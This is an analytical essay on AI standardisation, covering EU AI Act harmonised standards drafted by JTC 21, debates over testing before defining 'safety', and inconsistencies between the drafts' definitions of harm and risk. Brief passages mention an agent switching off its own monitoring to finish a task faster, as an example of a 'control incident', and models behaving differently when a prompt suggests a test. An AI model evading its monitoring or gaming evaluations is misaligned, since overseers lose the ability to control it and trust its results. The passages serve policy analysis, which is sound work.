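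Critics of the European approach can point to the almost three and a half years between the first request and the first citation. The amending law lists late standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. Supporters can fairly reply that the delay affected the technical detail and not the definitions. The Act's definition of risk stayed the same throughout, and a company could have used it to start a risk register in 2024. But a provider of a recruitment program also needs to know what evidence a regulator will accept, and the definition alone does not help with that.

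Makers of lifts, medical devices and other regulated products may have to comply with both the AI Act and an older product law. Under the amending law, the Commission should request standards that build on the harmonised standards for both, so that companies do not have to test and document the same thing twice. The committees will also have to reconcile two sets of terms. Unlike SC 42, they will not be free to choose between them, because both sets come from legislation.

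### Who takes part

The democratic argument for legal definitions is weaker at the lower levels. Parliament can require effective human oversight, but JTC 21 has to work out what a provider must do to show that its oversight is effective. Few members of the public can follow JTC 21's discussions.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish the members of JTC 21 or the interests they represent. The complainant also objected that meeting minutes were not public and argued that big technology companies dominate the work.

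The European Commission (2025) had already answered similar criticism in a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. It described CEN and CENELEC as private bodies and denied responsibility for the content of standards or how the bodies produce them. It wrote that its power is to review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. This complicates the argument that definitions should come from the law because lawmakers are accountable. The Council's paper describes a more active role, in which the Commission's AI Office takes part in working groups and continually assesses whether drafts meet the request. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can comment on a draft without having a vote, but together they make it hard to tell who is responsible for a particular clause.

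CEN and CENELEC defend the process as open. They say JTC 21 has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and non-governmental organisations, and they have set up a task group on inclusiveness. Anyone can respond to the public enquiries. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

These replies show that civil society groups can take part, but not how much influence they have compared with a company that can pay several engineers to attend every meeting. Without a list of members, outsiders cannot check the claim about big technology companies or the claim of wide participation. The accelerated procedure probably made matters worse, because it moved six drafts to a small group of already active people. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman sided with the complainant at least on openness. The European Ombudsman's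 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform meant to speed up standard-setting and give small companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The small-business association SMEunited responded in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) with the concern that the reform could reduce the role of standards to supporting EU legislation. Companies also use standards to make products compatible and to enter markets, and a system organised around the law may give those purposes less attention.

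### Differences from international standards

A company that sells AI in Europe and elsewhere may now need to follow two management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, which define central terms differently. Following both costs money, and the differing definitions recreate the problem that shared vocabularies were meant to solve.

The Commission replies that it prefers international standards and departs from them only where they do not match the Act. Under agreements between the European and international bodies, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full or cite it in their own. For logging, JTC 21 has been working on a European adoption of the international draft ISO/IEC 24970. A log entry with a time and a version number can serve a company and a regulator equally well, so there is less reason for the European and international texts to differ. A separate European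 text is easier to justify for risk and quality management, which depend on whose interests the company is supposed to protect.

JTC 21 has also tried to limit the extra work. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft quality-management standard includes one annex on how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001 and another for ISO 9001. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could use the first annex to find procedures and records that serve both standards. It would still have to redo its risk register if the register ranks risks by their cost to the company.

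## Starting from tests: the case for measuring before defining

The machinery committees and the European Union both settled their main terms before anyone wrote tests. Several AI institutes and developers instead want laboratories to agree now on how to test models, and would leave formal standards until later. Supporters can argue that AI changes too fast for committees to keep up, and that in the history of science good instruments have sometimes come before good definitions.

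They postpone a shared definition of words such as "safety" and "harm", but none of them proposes to test without defining anything. They define many testing terms in their documents, and in the most detailed one they ask evaluators to state what they are measuring before they start.

### What the institutes and OpenAI propose

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a plan to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the reason: AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk, and some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute does not seek to mandate requirements. Developers could try a practice for a few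 months and drop it if it failed, which is harder once the practice is part of a standard.

The fullest guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices and open questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, announced the list in the United States in *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The network completed its first guidance document in July.

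That document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It covers how to set an objective, choose a benchmark, design the procedure, run it and look for errors. It leaves out several kinds of test that matter for safety, including attacks on a model's safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a laboratory could follow all of the guidance, find that a model answers 62% of a set of virology questions correctly, and still not know whether that score is a cause for concern.

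The network defines 27 terms, such as "trial", "test item" and "rubric", but not "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its definitions of "safeguards" and "refusal" still depend on what counts as harmful. Safeguards are measures that prevent users from getting "harmful information or actions" from a model, and a refusal happens when a model declines a task because of its safeguards.

The network also explains "measurement construct", the thing a test is meant to measure, in two ways. The main text describes it as a specific concept or capability, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, while the list of terms describes it as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. The example in the main text barely fits the definition in the list, because an evaluator can measure the ability to answer science questions fairly directly by asking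 some.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next work on further practices, especially for testing agents. It also summarises papers by individual members. The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This is close to asking them to set a threshold before they test.

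In the United States, the main guidance on automated tests is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026. NAAIMES drew on it for three principles of test design: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be manageable. Yet the two use different terms for bringing out what a model can do, for instance by improving the prompt. NAAIMES calls this "capability elicitation", while NIST calls it "performance optimisation".

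NIST has since begun to cover some of the tests that the network left out. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft published on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses instead of "artificial intelligence".) Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with a model than with, say, an internet search. They come closer to measuring harm than a count of refusals, but they also need careful definitions. Suppose 40 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 55 of another 100 complete it using a model. One evaluator could report this as an uplift of 15 percentage points and another as an uplift of 38%.

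The US agencies do write some definitions early. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices and defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition would probably cover an agent that switches off its own monitoring to finish a task faster, but it would not cover one that does so on an attacker's instructions, even though the damage might be identical. In November, NIST (2026) also released draft terminology for attacks on AI systems, meant to give other standards a common language. NIST seems to decide whether to define or measure first according to the subject. The terminology for attacks draws on an established research literature, which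 "harm" from a chatbot lacks.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 21 September. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the company lists three areas that standards could cover:

- progress towards AI that helps to develop its successors, and how much research AI already does by itself inside a company;
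- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person;
- incidents, with shared levels of severity.

OpenAI says each government would decide whether to put these standards into law, and that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements. The plan would build on the existing institutes. The measurements would still need definitions. For example, if an AI agent runs 500 experiments overnight and a researcher spends ten minutes approving the list, one company could call that autonomous research and another could call it supervised.

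For example, definitions of "agent" already differ widely. The table applies three of them to a thermostat and to a chatbot that looks something up once before answering.

| Source | Definition of an agent | Thermostat | Chatbot with one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | An automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals | Arguably | Probably |
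| NAAIMES | A system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to do a task | No | Probably not, as it does not run in a loop |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An SI system that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions autonomously towards a specified goal | Only if it is an SI system | Probably |

### What laboratories can settle without defining safety

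The best argument for starting with tests is that laboratories can agree on test methods now, and many of their disagreements come from those methods rather than from the meaning of "safety". They use different prompts, give models different amounts of time to reason, and grade answers with different AI judges.

NAAIMES, for example, advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings using one set of questions and report the score on another. With a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune the prompt on 745 and keep 250 for the final result. If the evaluator instead tried 20 equally good prompts on the same 250 questions and reported the highest score, it would probably overstate the model's ability, because the highest score would partly reflect luck. The rule makes scores more trustworthy whatever subject the questions cover.

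The same is true of the advice on AI judges, which is that evaluators should compare a judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample and consider using more than one judge. If two judges disagree about 200 answers out of 1,000, the laboratory knows that its instructions are unclear and can see which answers caused the disagreement. Those 200 answers would help a committee define "harmful response" more than further discussion would.

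Good records also reduce the work of adopting a definition after testing. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to keep full logs, including every question and answer. Suppose the two laboratories that tested the chatbot kept such logs, and a committee later defines a harmful response as one that gives usable help. The laboratory that reported 10% can regrade its 100 answers in a day or so and report 0.8%, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. NAAIMES also recommends version numbers that distinguish significant changes to a test from minor ones, so a reader could see that the two figures came from different versions.

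Regrading cannot make up for requests that were never included in the test. Whoever chose the 1,000 requests already had some idea of what is dangerous. If that person thought of weapons and fraud but not of stalking, the logs contain no answers about stalking to regrade under a later definition.

### The argument from speed

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

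Formal standards move much more slowly. SC 42's amendment on generative AI is on course to take almost three years, and ISO reviews its published standards at least once every five years. A committee that began defining a worrying level of this kind of reasoning in March would probably still have been working on its first draft in November. By then, a model would have passed most of the levels the committee was likely to consider. Evaluators who already had a test could at least report the model's progress.

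This is a strong argument against waiting for a formal standard before testing, but a weaker one against definitions, because the test is the part of ARC-AGI-3 that is going out of date. Once several models score close to 100%, the test can't be used to distinguish them, and its owners will need a harder one. To say whether the harder test measures the same ability, they will need a description of the ability that doesn't depend on either test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC test, provides one by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. This definition has outlasted two versions of the test and may well outlast the third.

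Official vocabulary can also change suddenly. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported on 30 September 2026 that a presidential order had renamed the whole field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's drafts now refer to "SI systems". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

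Test scores can remain comparable when official terms change, which gives some support to measuring before defining. A laboratory that ran a benchmark in August and again in November can compare the scores, whatever the government calls the model. But a lawyer comparing a contract based on ISO/IEC 22989 with a NIST draft must first decide whether an "SI system" is the same thing as an "AI system".

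### Thermometers before temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people learned to measure temperature before they could say what it was. The first thermometer makers had no theory of heat, but they knew that some things felt hotter than others, and that liquid in a glass tube rose when they put it in something that felt hotter. This was enough to start correcting the sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

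To mark a scale on a thermometer, makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was an obvious choice, but careful measurements with thermometers showed that its temperature varied with the vessel, the air dissolved in the water and how hard it was boiling. In 1777 a Royal Society committee chaired by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the reading was steadier.

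The marks between freezing and boiling were harder to place. Mercury and alcohol thermometers can agree at those two points but disagree halfway between them. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter seems to need an instrument that already measures temperature correctly.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without a theory by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. AI laboratories can test their AI judges the same way. If two judges with the same instructions but different underlying models grade the same answers differently, at least one is unreliable, and laboratories can find this out without defining harm.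 Agreement is weaker evidence, because both judges may make the same mistake.

The theory came soon afterwards. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed defining temperature by the work that an ideal heat engine could do, without relying on any particular substance. He revised the idea in the 1850s, and his experiments with James Joule showed how far temperatures measured with real gases depart from his definition. Scientists could then correct the air thermometers that had helped them develop the theory. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each generation uses the instruments and ideas it inherits to build better ones, which expose the faults of the old.

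An international definition came last, in 1954, when the General Conference on Weights and Measures fixed the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid and vapour exist together, at exactly 273.16 kelvin. Since 2019 the kelvin has instead been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Laboratories now measure the triple point, and it is still 273.16 kelvin to within about a ten-thousandth of a degree, so thermometers already in use did not need new scales.

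This history supports the view that a rough instrument can be useful before anyone can define what it measures. It fits AI less well in other ways. More than two centuries passed between Fahrenheit's thermometers and the 1954 definition, so anyone who favors starting from tests because it is faster should be careful about citing temperature. Water also cannot learn from being tested, whereas a developer may train a model on published test questions, and NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test.

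The most important difference is that thermometer makers started from a comparison almost everyone accepted, that boiling water is hotter than ice, while assessors of AI safety may not even agree on whether GPT-5 is safer than GPT-2. The order is usually clearer within a single capability. A model that can break into ten computer networks in a test is better at hacking than one that can break into two of them. The analogy therefore suits capability tests, which are mostly what the network's guidance covers. It helps much less with harm and acceptable risk, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

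### When a test becomes the definition

Critics worry that a provisional test will become a permanent definition without anyone deciding that it should. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, but people often use IQ scores as if that definition were final.

This could happen with a chatbot. A research group counts refusals because a computer can recognise them easily. Other groups use the same method to compare results, developers train their models to score well, and buyers start to write a "safety score" into contracts. If a committee then proposes defining safety as giving no usable help, the change would make years of results hard to compare and some good scores look bad, so companies with good scores would have a reason to vote against it.

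NAAIMES recognises part of this problem. It warns that automated grading favours concepts that machines can score easily, and that evaluators may end up measuring a substitute for what they care about. It recommends treating automation as a separate decision and checking the results against human judgement. This should help a careful evaluator, but it doesn't stop others from misusing the score.

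Shared software could speed up the process. The AI Security Institute has published a playbook with links to open-source code, and it invites other organisations to model their own testing platforms on it. This makes good practice much easier to copy. A default setting in widely used code can also spread further than a definition in a standard, because engineers keep the default unless they make the effort to change it.

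A company that both defines a term and chooses the test for it has even more freedom. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models could work as an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction" and used its own metrics to decide that it had succeeded. The definition doesn't specify the number of tasks, their difficulty or the required success rate. OpenAI may well be right, but an outsider who used different tasks could reach the opposite conclusion with equal support from the definition.

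OpenAI has since offered a more exact measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post published on 30 November that proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold, but does not say what the threshold should be. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options.

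Anyone can calculate perplexity, so it is harder to reinterpret than a term like "research intern". But the figure depends on which text the model predicts and how software splits that text into tokens, and it does not measure what the model can do with what it knows. OpenAI has published how its scores changed over time. If other developers adopt the same text to compare themselves with that record, OpenAI will have chosen what counts as progress for all of them.

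### Who would own the tests

The question of ownership became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States.

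Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules. In a 13 September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he said the disagreement was about who should write the rules, who can take part and whose interests they serve.

Cohere competes with these companies, so it has interests of its own. But ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much a test's owner can affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Both results are legitimate, since the first shows how the model does under common conditions and the second shows what it can do with suitable tools. An industry body that allowed adapted setups for its founders' models and tested all other models on the standard one could move a score by about 30 points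 without changing any questions. If the test measured a dangerous ability, the founders would instead have an incentive to use whichever setup gave their models the lower score.

Defenders of the plan have answers to some of these objections. Hassabis argues that large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and world-class staff, and that most of the money would probably have to come from industry. Eight days after Gomez's post, OpenAI published its proposal for global standards. Constantin reports that it calls for consultation with developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and for standards that do not favour particular companies, countries or business models. This addresses who gets to participate, but consultation is weaker than a vote, and the proposal concerns international standards rather than the industry body's rules.

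The comparison with FINRA also depends on government supervision of the self-regulator, which AI lacks. The firms that FINRA oversees pay for it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and has to approve most of its rules. American AI companies have so far acted voluntarily. Leong reports that technology executives signed a framework for self-regulation with President Trump, and OpenAI has said it will develop industry standards "with or without government support".

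Public institutes could own the tests instead, but they depend on the same companies. The UK institute has no legal power to make developers share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. An institute in that position may hesitate to adopt a definition that would make an important developer's model fail.

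Some British politicians want to deal with both problems. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the control of AI risks. It starts with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, then covers the lack of statutory powers to access models. Those powers would let the institute test a model that its developer would rather keep private, but Parliament, or another body with the authority, would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

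## Whether definitions survive copying and revision

Committees, lawmakers and laboratories can write definitions that other people have to use. A committee writing a new standard can cite an existing definition or copy it, with or without changes, and somebody may later revise the original. The definition survives if it still covers the same events in every document.

Three drafts from JTC 21, the committee writing European standards for the AI Act, make it possible to check whether definitions survive copying and revision. The quality draft, prEN 18286, is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (October 2025). The risk draft, prEN 18228, and the logging draft, prEN 18229-1, both date from May 2026, and their definitions appear in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. JTC 21 sent all three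 out for comment with a warning that the text could change. Only the quality draft has since become a published standard, EN 18286:2026, and its final text differs from the draft.

### Two versions of harm

The Act defines risk in terms of harm but does not define harm, so JTC 21 had to supply a definition. In the quality draft, harm means "injury or damage to health", interference with fundamental rights, "or damage to property or the environment". The logging draft's definition covers only health and fundamental rights, but a note adds that damage to property or the environment counts when it can lead to injury or interference with somebody's rights.

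Both drafts credit prEN 18228 for their definition of harm, but the quality draft cites entry 3.3 and the logging draft cites entry 3.6.3. In the May 2026 risk draft, entry 3.6.3 defines harm in the same words as the logging draft, including the condition on property. Number 3.3 is now the heading for a group of terms about testing.

The quality draft was probably accurate when JTC 21 wrote it. The committee recorded only one change to the borrowed definition, an added note, and described its source as a working draft. It seems to have narrowed the definition afterwards in the risk draft, where it took "harm" from Guide 51 and recorded that it had deleted damage to property and the environment.

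The difference can decide whether a system passes a test. In an invented example, an AI system controls the cranes in an automated warehouse. Nobody can enter the storage area while the cranes have power, and a retailer owns all the stock. In a trial of 10,000 lifts, the system drops 12 pallets and breaks their contents. Ten fall in the storage area and two at a loading bay where people work, but nobody is hurt. The provider has set a limit of 0.05% for drops that cause harm.

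| | Quality draft | Risk draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 drops in the closed area | Harm | Not harm |
| 2 drops at the loading bay | Harm | Harm, because the damage there could injure somebody |
| Rate | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

Under the quality draft's wording, the provider would use its risk file to list drops in the closed area, estimate how likely and serious they are, and describe what it has done about them. The provider could leave these drops out of the file under the risk draft's wording.

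The answer might change if the pallets held furniture that families had put into storage. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to property, so an assessor could argue that breaking the furniture interferes with a fundamental right. The damage would then count as harm under the note. This argument is weaker for the retailer's stock, because JTC 21 defines fundamental rights as those held by human beings. It also distinguishes rights that private companies must protect from those that bind only states. JTC 21 may therefore have excluded less property than it appears to, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about how much.

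The narrower definition arguably fits the Act better, since the requirements for high-risk systems protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. But problems arise when a company uses both documents for the same system. Under the quality draft, a letter from the retailer about broken stock is a complaint, because it claims that the system has caused harm. Staff who pass the letter to the risk team may find that the risk file has no entry for such damage.

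JTC 21 also left traces of the wider meaning of "harm" in the risk draft. It copied the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment", but attached the number of its own narrower definition to the word "harm". Replacing the word with that definition produces a serious injury to property, which makes no sense. If shelving collapsed in the closed area and destroyed €2 million of stock, the provider would presumably have to report a serious incident, within 15 days under the quality draft. Yet the provider could have followed the risk draft without considering that the shelving might collapse.

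### Changes that a source note misses

The quality draft names the risk draft as its source for seven terms, including harm. None of the seven entry numbers leads to the right definition in the May 2026 version.

| Term | Entry cited in October 2025 | Entry in May 2026 | Difference in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3.3 | 3.6.3 | Property and the environment count only on a condition |
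| Risk | 3.19 | 3.6.5 | "That event" has become "that harm" |
| Risk management | 3.25 | 3.2.6 | None |
| Severity | 3.27 | 3.6.4 | Consequences of a hazard, not of harm |
| Verification | 3.30 | 3.2.9 | None, but a note on fundamental rights has gone |
| Fundamental rights | 3.36 | 3.5.1 | None |
| Affected person | 3.41 | 3.5.8 | Only people whom the system affects adversely |

The change to "severity" could alter a risk estimate. Suppose a care robot sometimes hands a patient the wrong pill, with a 1-in-100 chance of causing nausea and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing death. An assessor who rates the consequences of each harm records a common mild risk and a rare serious one. An assessor who rates the possible consequences of the hazard (the wrong pill) might pair the severity of death with the 1-in-100 probability of nausea, which would overstate the chance of death a thousandfold. A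 careful assessor would avoid this mistake, but it is harder to make with the older wording.

The change to the definition of "affected person" probably matters less. The quality draft's definition covers everyone a recruitment program has an impact on, including applicants who get a job because of it, while the risk draft's covers only those who lose out. A provider consulting affected people before launch cannot yet know who will lose out, so it would probably approach the same groups under either definition.

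A definition can also change meaning while its wording stays the same. JTC 21 copied "hazard" into the risk draft from Guide 51 as a "potential source of harm" and recorded only that it had added notes. But it had also changed the definition of "harm", so the cranes in the closed area are a hazard under Guide 51 but not under the risk draft. The meaning of "risk" changed in the same way, though the committee recorded it as an unmodified copy. The source notes are accurate, but they cover only changes to the entry, not changes to the defined words it uses.

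Similarly, ISO's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", but JTC 21 deleted those words in the quality draft, and said so. The deletion also changed the meaning of "conformity", even though JTC 21 copied its definition, "fulfilment of a requirement", unaltered. For example, a customer might expect a chatbot sold in Portugal to answer in Portuguese even if no document mentions it. A chatbot that answered only in English could fail to conform under ISO's wording but would conform under the draft's, because nobody had stated that expectation.

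JTC 21 was more open about limiting "quality" to compliance, with a note contrasting this with the wider meaning in ISO 9001. A company that follows both standards still has to keep the two meanings apart. A target of answering customer calls within two minutes could be a quality objective under ISO 9001, but quality objectives under the quality draft are there to ensure that the company meets regulatory requirements.

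Some source notes are wrong or incomplete. The logging draft cites the risk draft for "hazard" without recording any change, but the notes under the two entries differ. In the risk draft, vulnerabilities can cause a hazard, whereas in the logging draft they can be hazards if they are a source of harm. The three drafts also take their definition of "life cycle" from the same international standard on systems engineering, but each cites it differently, and one cites an older edition. The definitions differ only in whether a life cycle begins with "conception" or "inception", which is unlikely to confuse readers.

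Terms copied from the Act stayed much more consistent. "AI system", "provider" and "deployer" have almost identical definitions in all three drafts. The main slip is in the quality draft, where the "organization" rather than the "provider" decides a system's intended purpose, and the source note does not mention the change. The terms from the Act probably stayed more consistent because the Act was already in force when JTC 21 copied from it, while the risk draft was still changing. Seven terms from one draft are a small sample, but they suggest that a stable source matters more than careful copying.

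Even when its source is stable, a definition can cause inconsistency if it leaves a word undefined. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, copies the Act's definition of risk and gives an entry number for "probability" but none for "harm". Its separate definition of cybersecurity risk has a note about harm "to an organization". The theft of a model that costs its developer €10 million in sales would be a cybersecurity risk under this draft, but the draft risk standard is not intended for risks that organisations face. Under the cybersecurity draft, providers may feed cybersecurity risks into their overall risk process, so the security team might pass on a risk that the risk team's standard is not intended to cover.

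### References to the wrong entry

JTC 21 defines "performance" twice in the quality draft. For a quality management system it means a "measurable result", and for an AI system it means the ability to achieve the intended purpose. Labels in angle brackets show which definition applies to which system. The draft's web copy from iTeh Standards lacks these labels, perhaps because the software processed the brackets as code. Readers of that copy may not know which definition applies, although the headings above the definitions partly indicate this.

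A wrong entry number can leave a definition ambiguous. The quality draft defines continual improvement as "recurring activity to enhance performance (3.1.26)", but entry 3.1.26 defines "systematic". Performance is defined twice, at 3.1.23 and 3.2.4. Suppose a provider cuts the time it takes to answer complaints from ten days to two, while its model's error rate stays at 4%. It has improved the performance of its management system but not its AI system, and the entry number does not show which kind of performance the definition refers to.

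The committee probably meant the management system. The numbers given for "top management" and, in several places, for "regulatory requirement" are also three too high. This suggests that somebody deleted three earlier entries without updating every reference.

The other two drafts contain similar errors. In the risk draft, the definition of informed consent mentions "real-world conditions testing", but the number after that term is for the entry "test completion report". In the logging draft, a note copied with the definition of harm refers to "AI system (3.2.1)", but entry 3.2.1 in that draft defines a biometric probe, such as a face image that software compares with a database. Software that follows the numbers could reach the wrong definition, though human readers seldom will, because they can see the term next to the number.

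Wrong references between documents can do more damage. The quality draft refers readers to clause 5.6 of the risk draft for advice on reviewing risks when new information arrives, but in May 2026 the risk draft had no such clause and covered the subject in clauses 11 and 12. The quality draft also recommends Annex F on fundamental rights. At that time the risk draft's annexes ran only from A to E, apart from the one on the law, and fundamental rights were in Annex C. The quality draft also gives the number prEN 18284 to both the dataset standard and the conformity assessment standard.

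One of these references affects testing directly. The quality draft refers providers to prEN 18229-2 on testing accuracy, and its bibliography titles that document "Accuracy and robustness". JTC 21 has since reorganised the series. According to the data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency. A tester looking there for a way to measure accuracy would find rules about explaining a system to its users.

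### When standards cite each other in a circle

The reference clauses of the three drafts form a circle.

| Draft | Normative references |
|---|---|
| Quality, prEN 18286 | None |
| Risk, prEN 18228 | The logging draft |
| Logging, prEN 18229-1 | The risk draft, the final draft of the quality standard, and ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging |

The risk and logging drafts thus depend on each other, but this need not be a logical error. The logging draft takes its definition of "harm" from the risk draft. There, JTC 21 explains the word in terms of injury, health and rights without referring readers back to the logging draft, so anyone who looks it up finds an answer.

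A circle between tasks can be harmless too. Under the logging draft, a provider decides what to record based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep its logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The risk draft has clauses on collecting information after a system goes on sale, and logs are an obvious source. The provider can start by listing hazards, choose what to log, and add hazards to the list when it finds new ones in the logs. Machinery designers repeat similar steps when they follow ISO 12100.

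Two requirements that depend only on each other are a different matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that a logging standard required providers to keep logs for at least as long as the interval between risk reviews. Suppose also that a risk standard required them to hold reviews at intervals no longer than the period for which they keep logs. If *L* is the period for keeping logs and *R* is the interval between reviews, both rules amount to the same condition:

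*L* ≥ *R*

A provider meets both rules if it keeps logs for a day and reviews its risks every day, or if it keeps logs for ten years and reviews its risks once a decade. Each committee could believe that the other had set a limit, when neither had. A minimum of six months for *L* and a maximum of three months for *R* would fix the problem.

Editors can check for circular references by following each term or quantity from one document to the next. A circular reference is harmless if every path ends in ordinary words, a number or a decision that a named person has to make. If a path only leads back to where it started, the requirement is undefined.

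A requirement can also disappear if the cited document changes. The risk draft still cites the logging draft under an old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the May 2026 version of the logging draft covers only logging. If a clause of the risk draft relied on the logging draft for human oversight rules, a provider that followed the reference would not find them.

The catalogue entries give publication dates of 30 March 2027 for the risk standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. If CEN keeps to these dates, some requirements in the risk standard will refer to an unpublished document for two months. CEN could avoid this by publishing the two standards together.

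Later revisions would be harder to coordinate. Suppose both standards come out in 2027 with dated references to each other, and CEN revises the logging standard in 2030. The risk standard would still require the 2027 logging rules. A company following the current edition of each standard would therefore have to meet both the 2030 logging rules and any 2027 logging rules that the risk standard relies on.

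The quality draft avoids these problems because it has no normative references. For the same reason, EN 18286 did not have to wait for the other standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. If it had depended on the risk standard, it might have come out more than eight months later.

The link between the two documents is weaker as a result. Under the quality draft, a provider must run a risk management system and "can" use prEN 18228 for it, in whole or in part. A provider could therefore follow the quality standard while using a different method and definition of harm. Under an annex to the draft, the clause on risk management supports compliance only if the provider's risk system meets Article 9 of the Act. This condition protects the law's requirements, but it does not keep the wording of the two documents consistent.

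### What changed after the drafts

JTC 21 continued to revise the quality standard after October 2025. In the October version, "traceability" was defined at entry 3.3.6 and referred to tracing the history of an AI system. The logging draft cites entry 3.3.2 of the standard's final draft for the term, and its definition refers to tracing the system "and its history", which suggests that the committee reworded the entry as well as renumbering it. The standard's catalogue description also has a new sentence saying that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems.

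These changes do not settle whether EN 18286:2026 still counts all damage to property as harm. The committee had some opportunity to revise that definition, since it sent out the risk draft on 7 May 2026, five weeks before voting on the quality standard closed. However, the text that members voted on was probably finalized earlier. CEN-CENELEC describes the standard as part of a broader suite, so a company that buys it may reasonably expect the terms to match. The company would be wise to compare the definitions of harm in the two documents before setting up a risk file.

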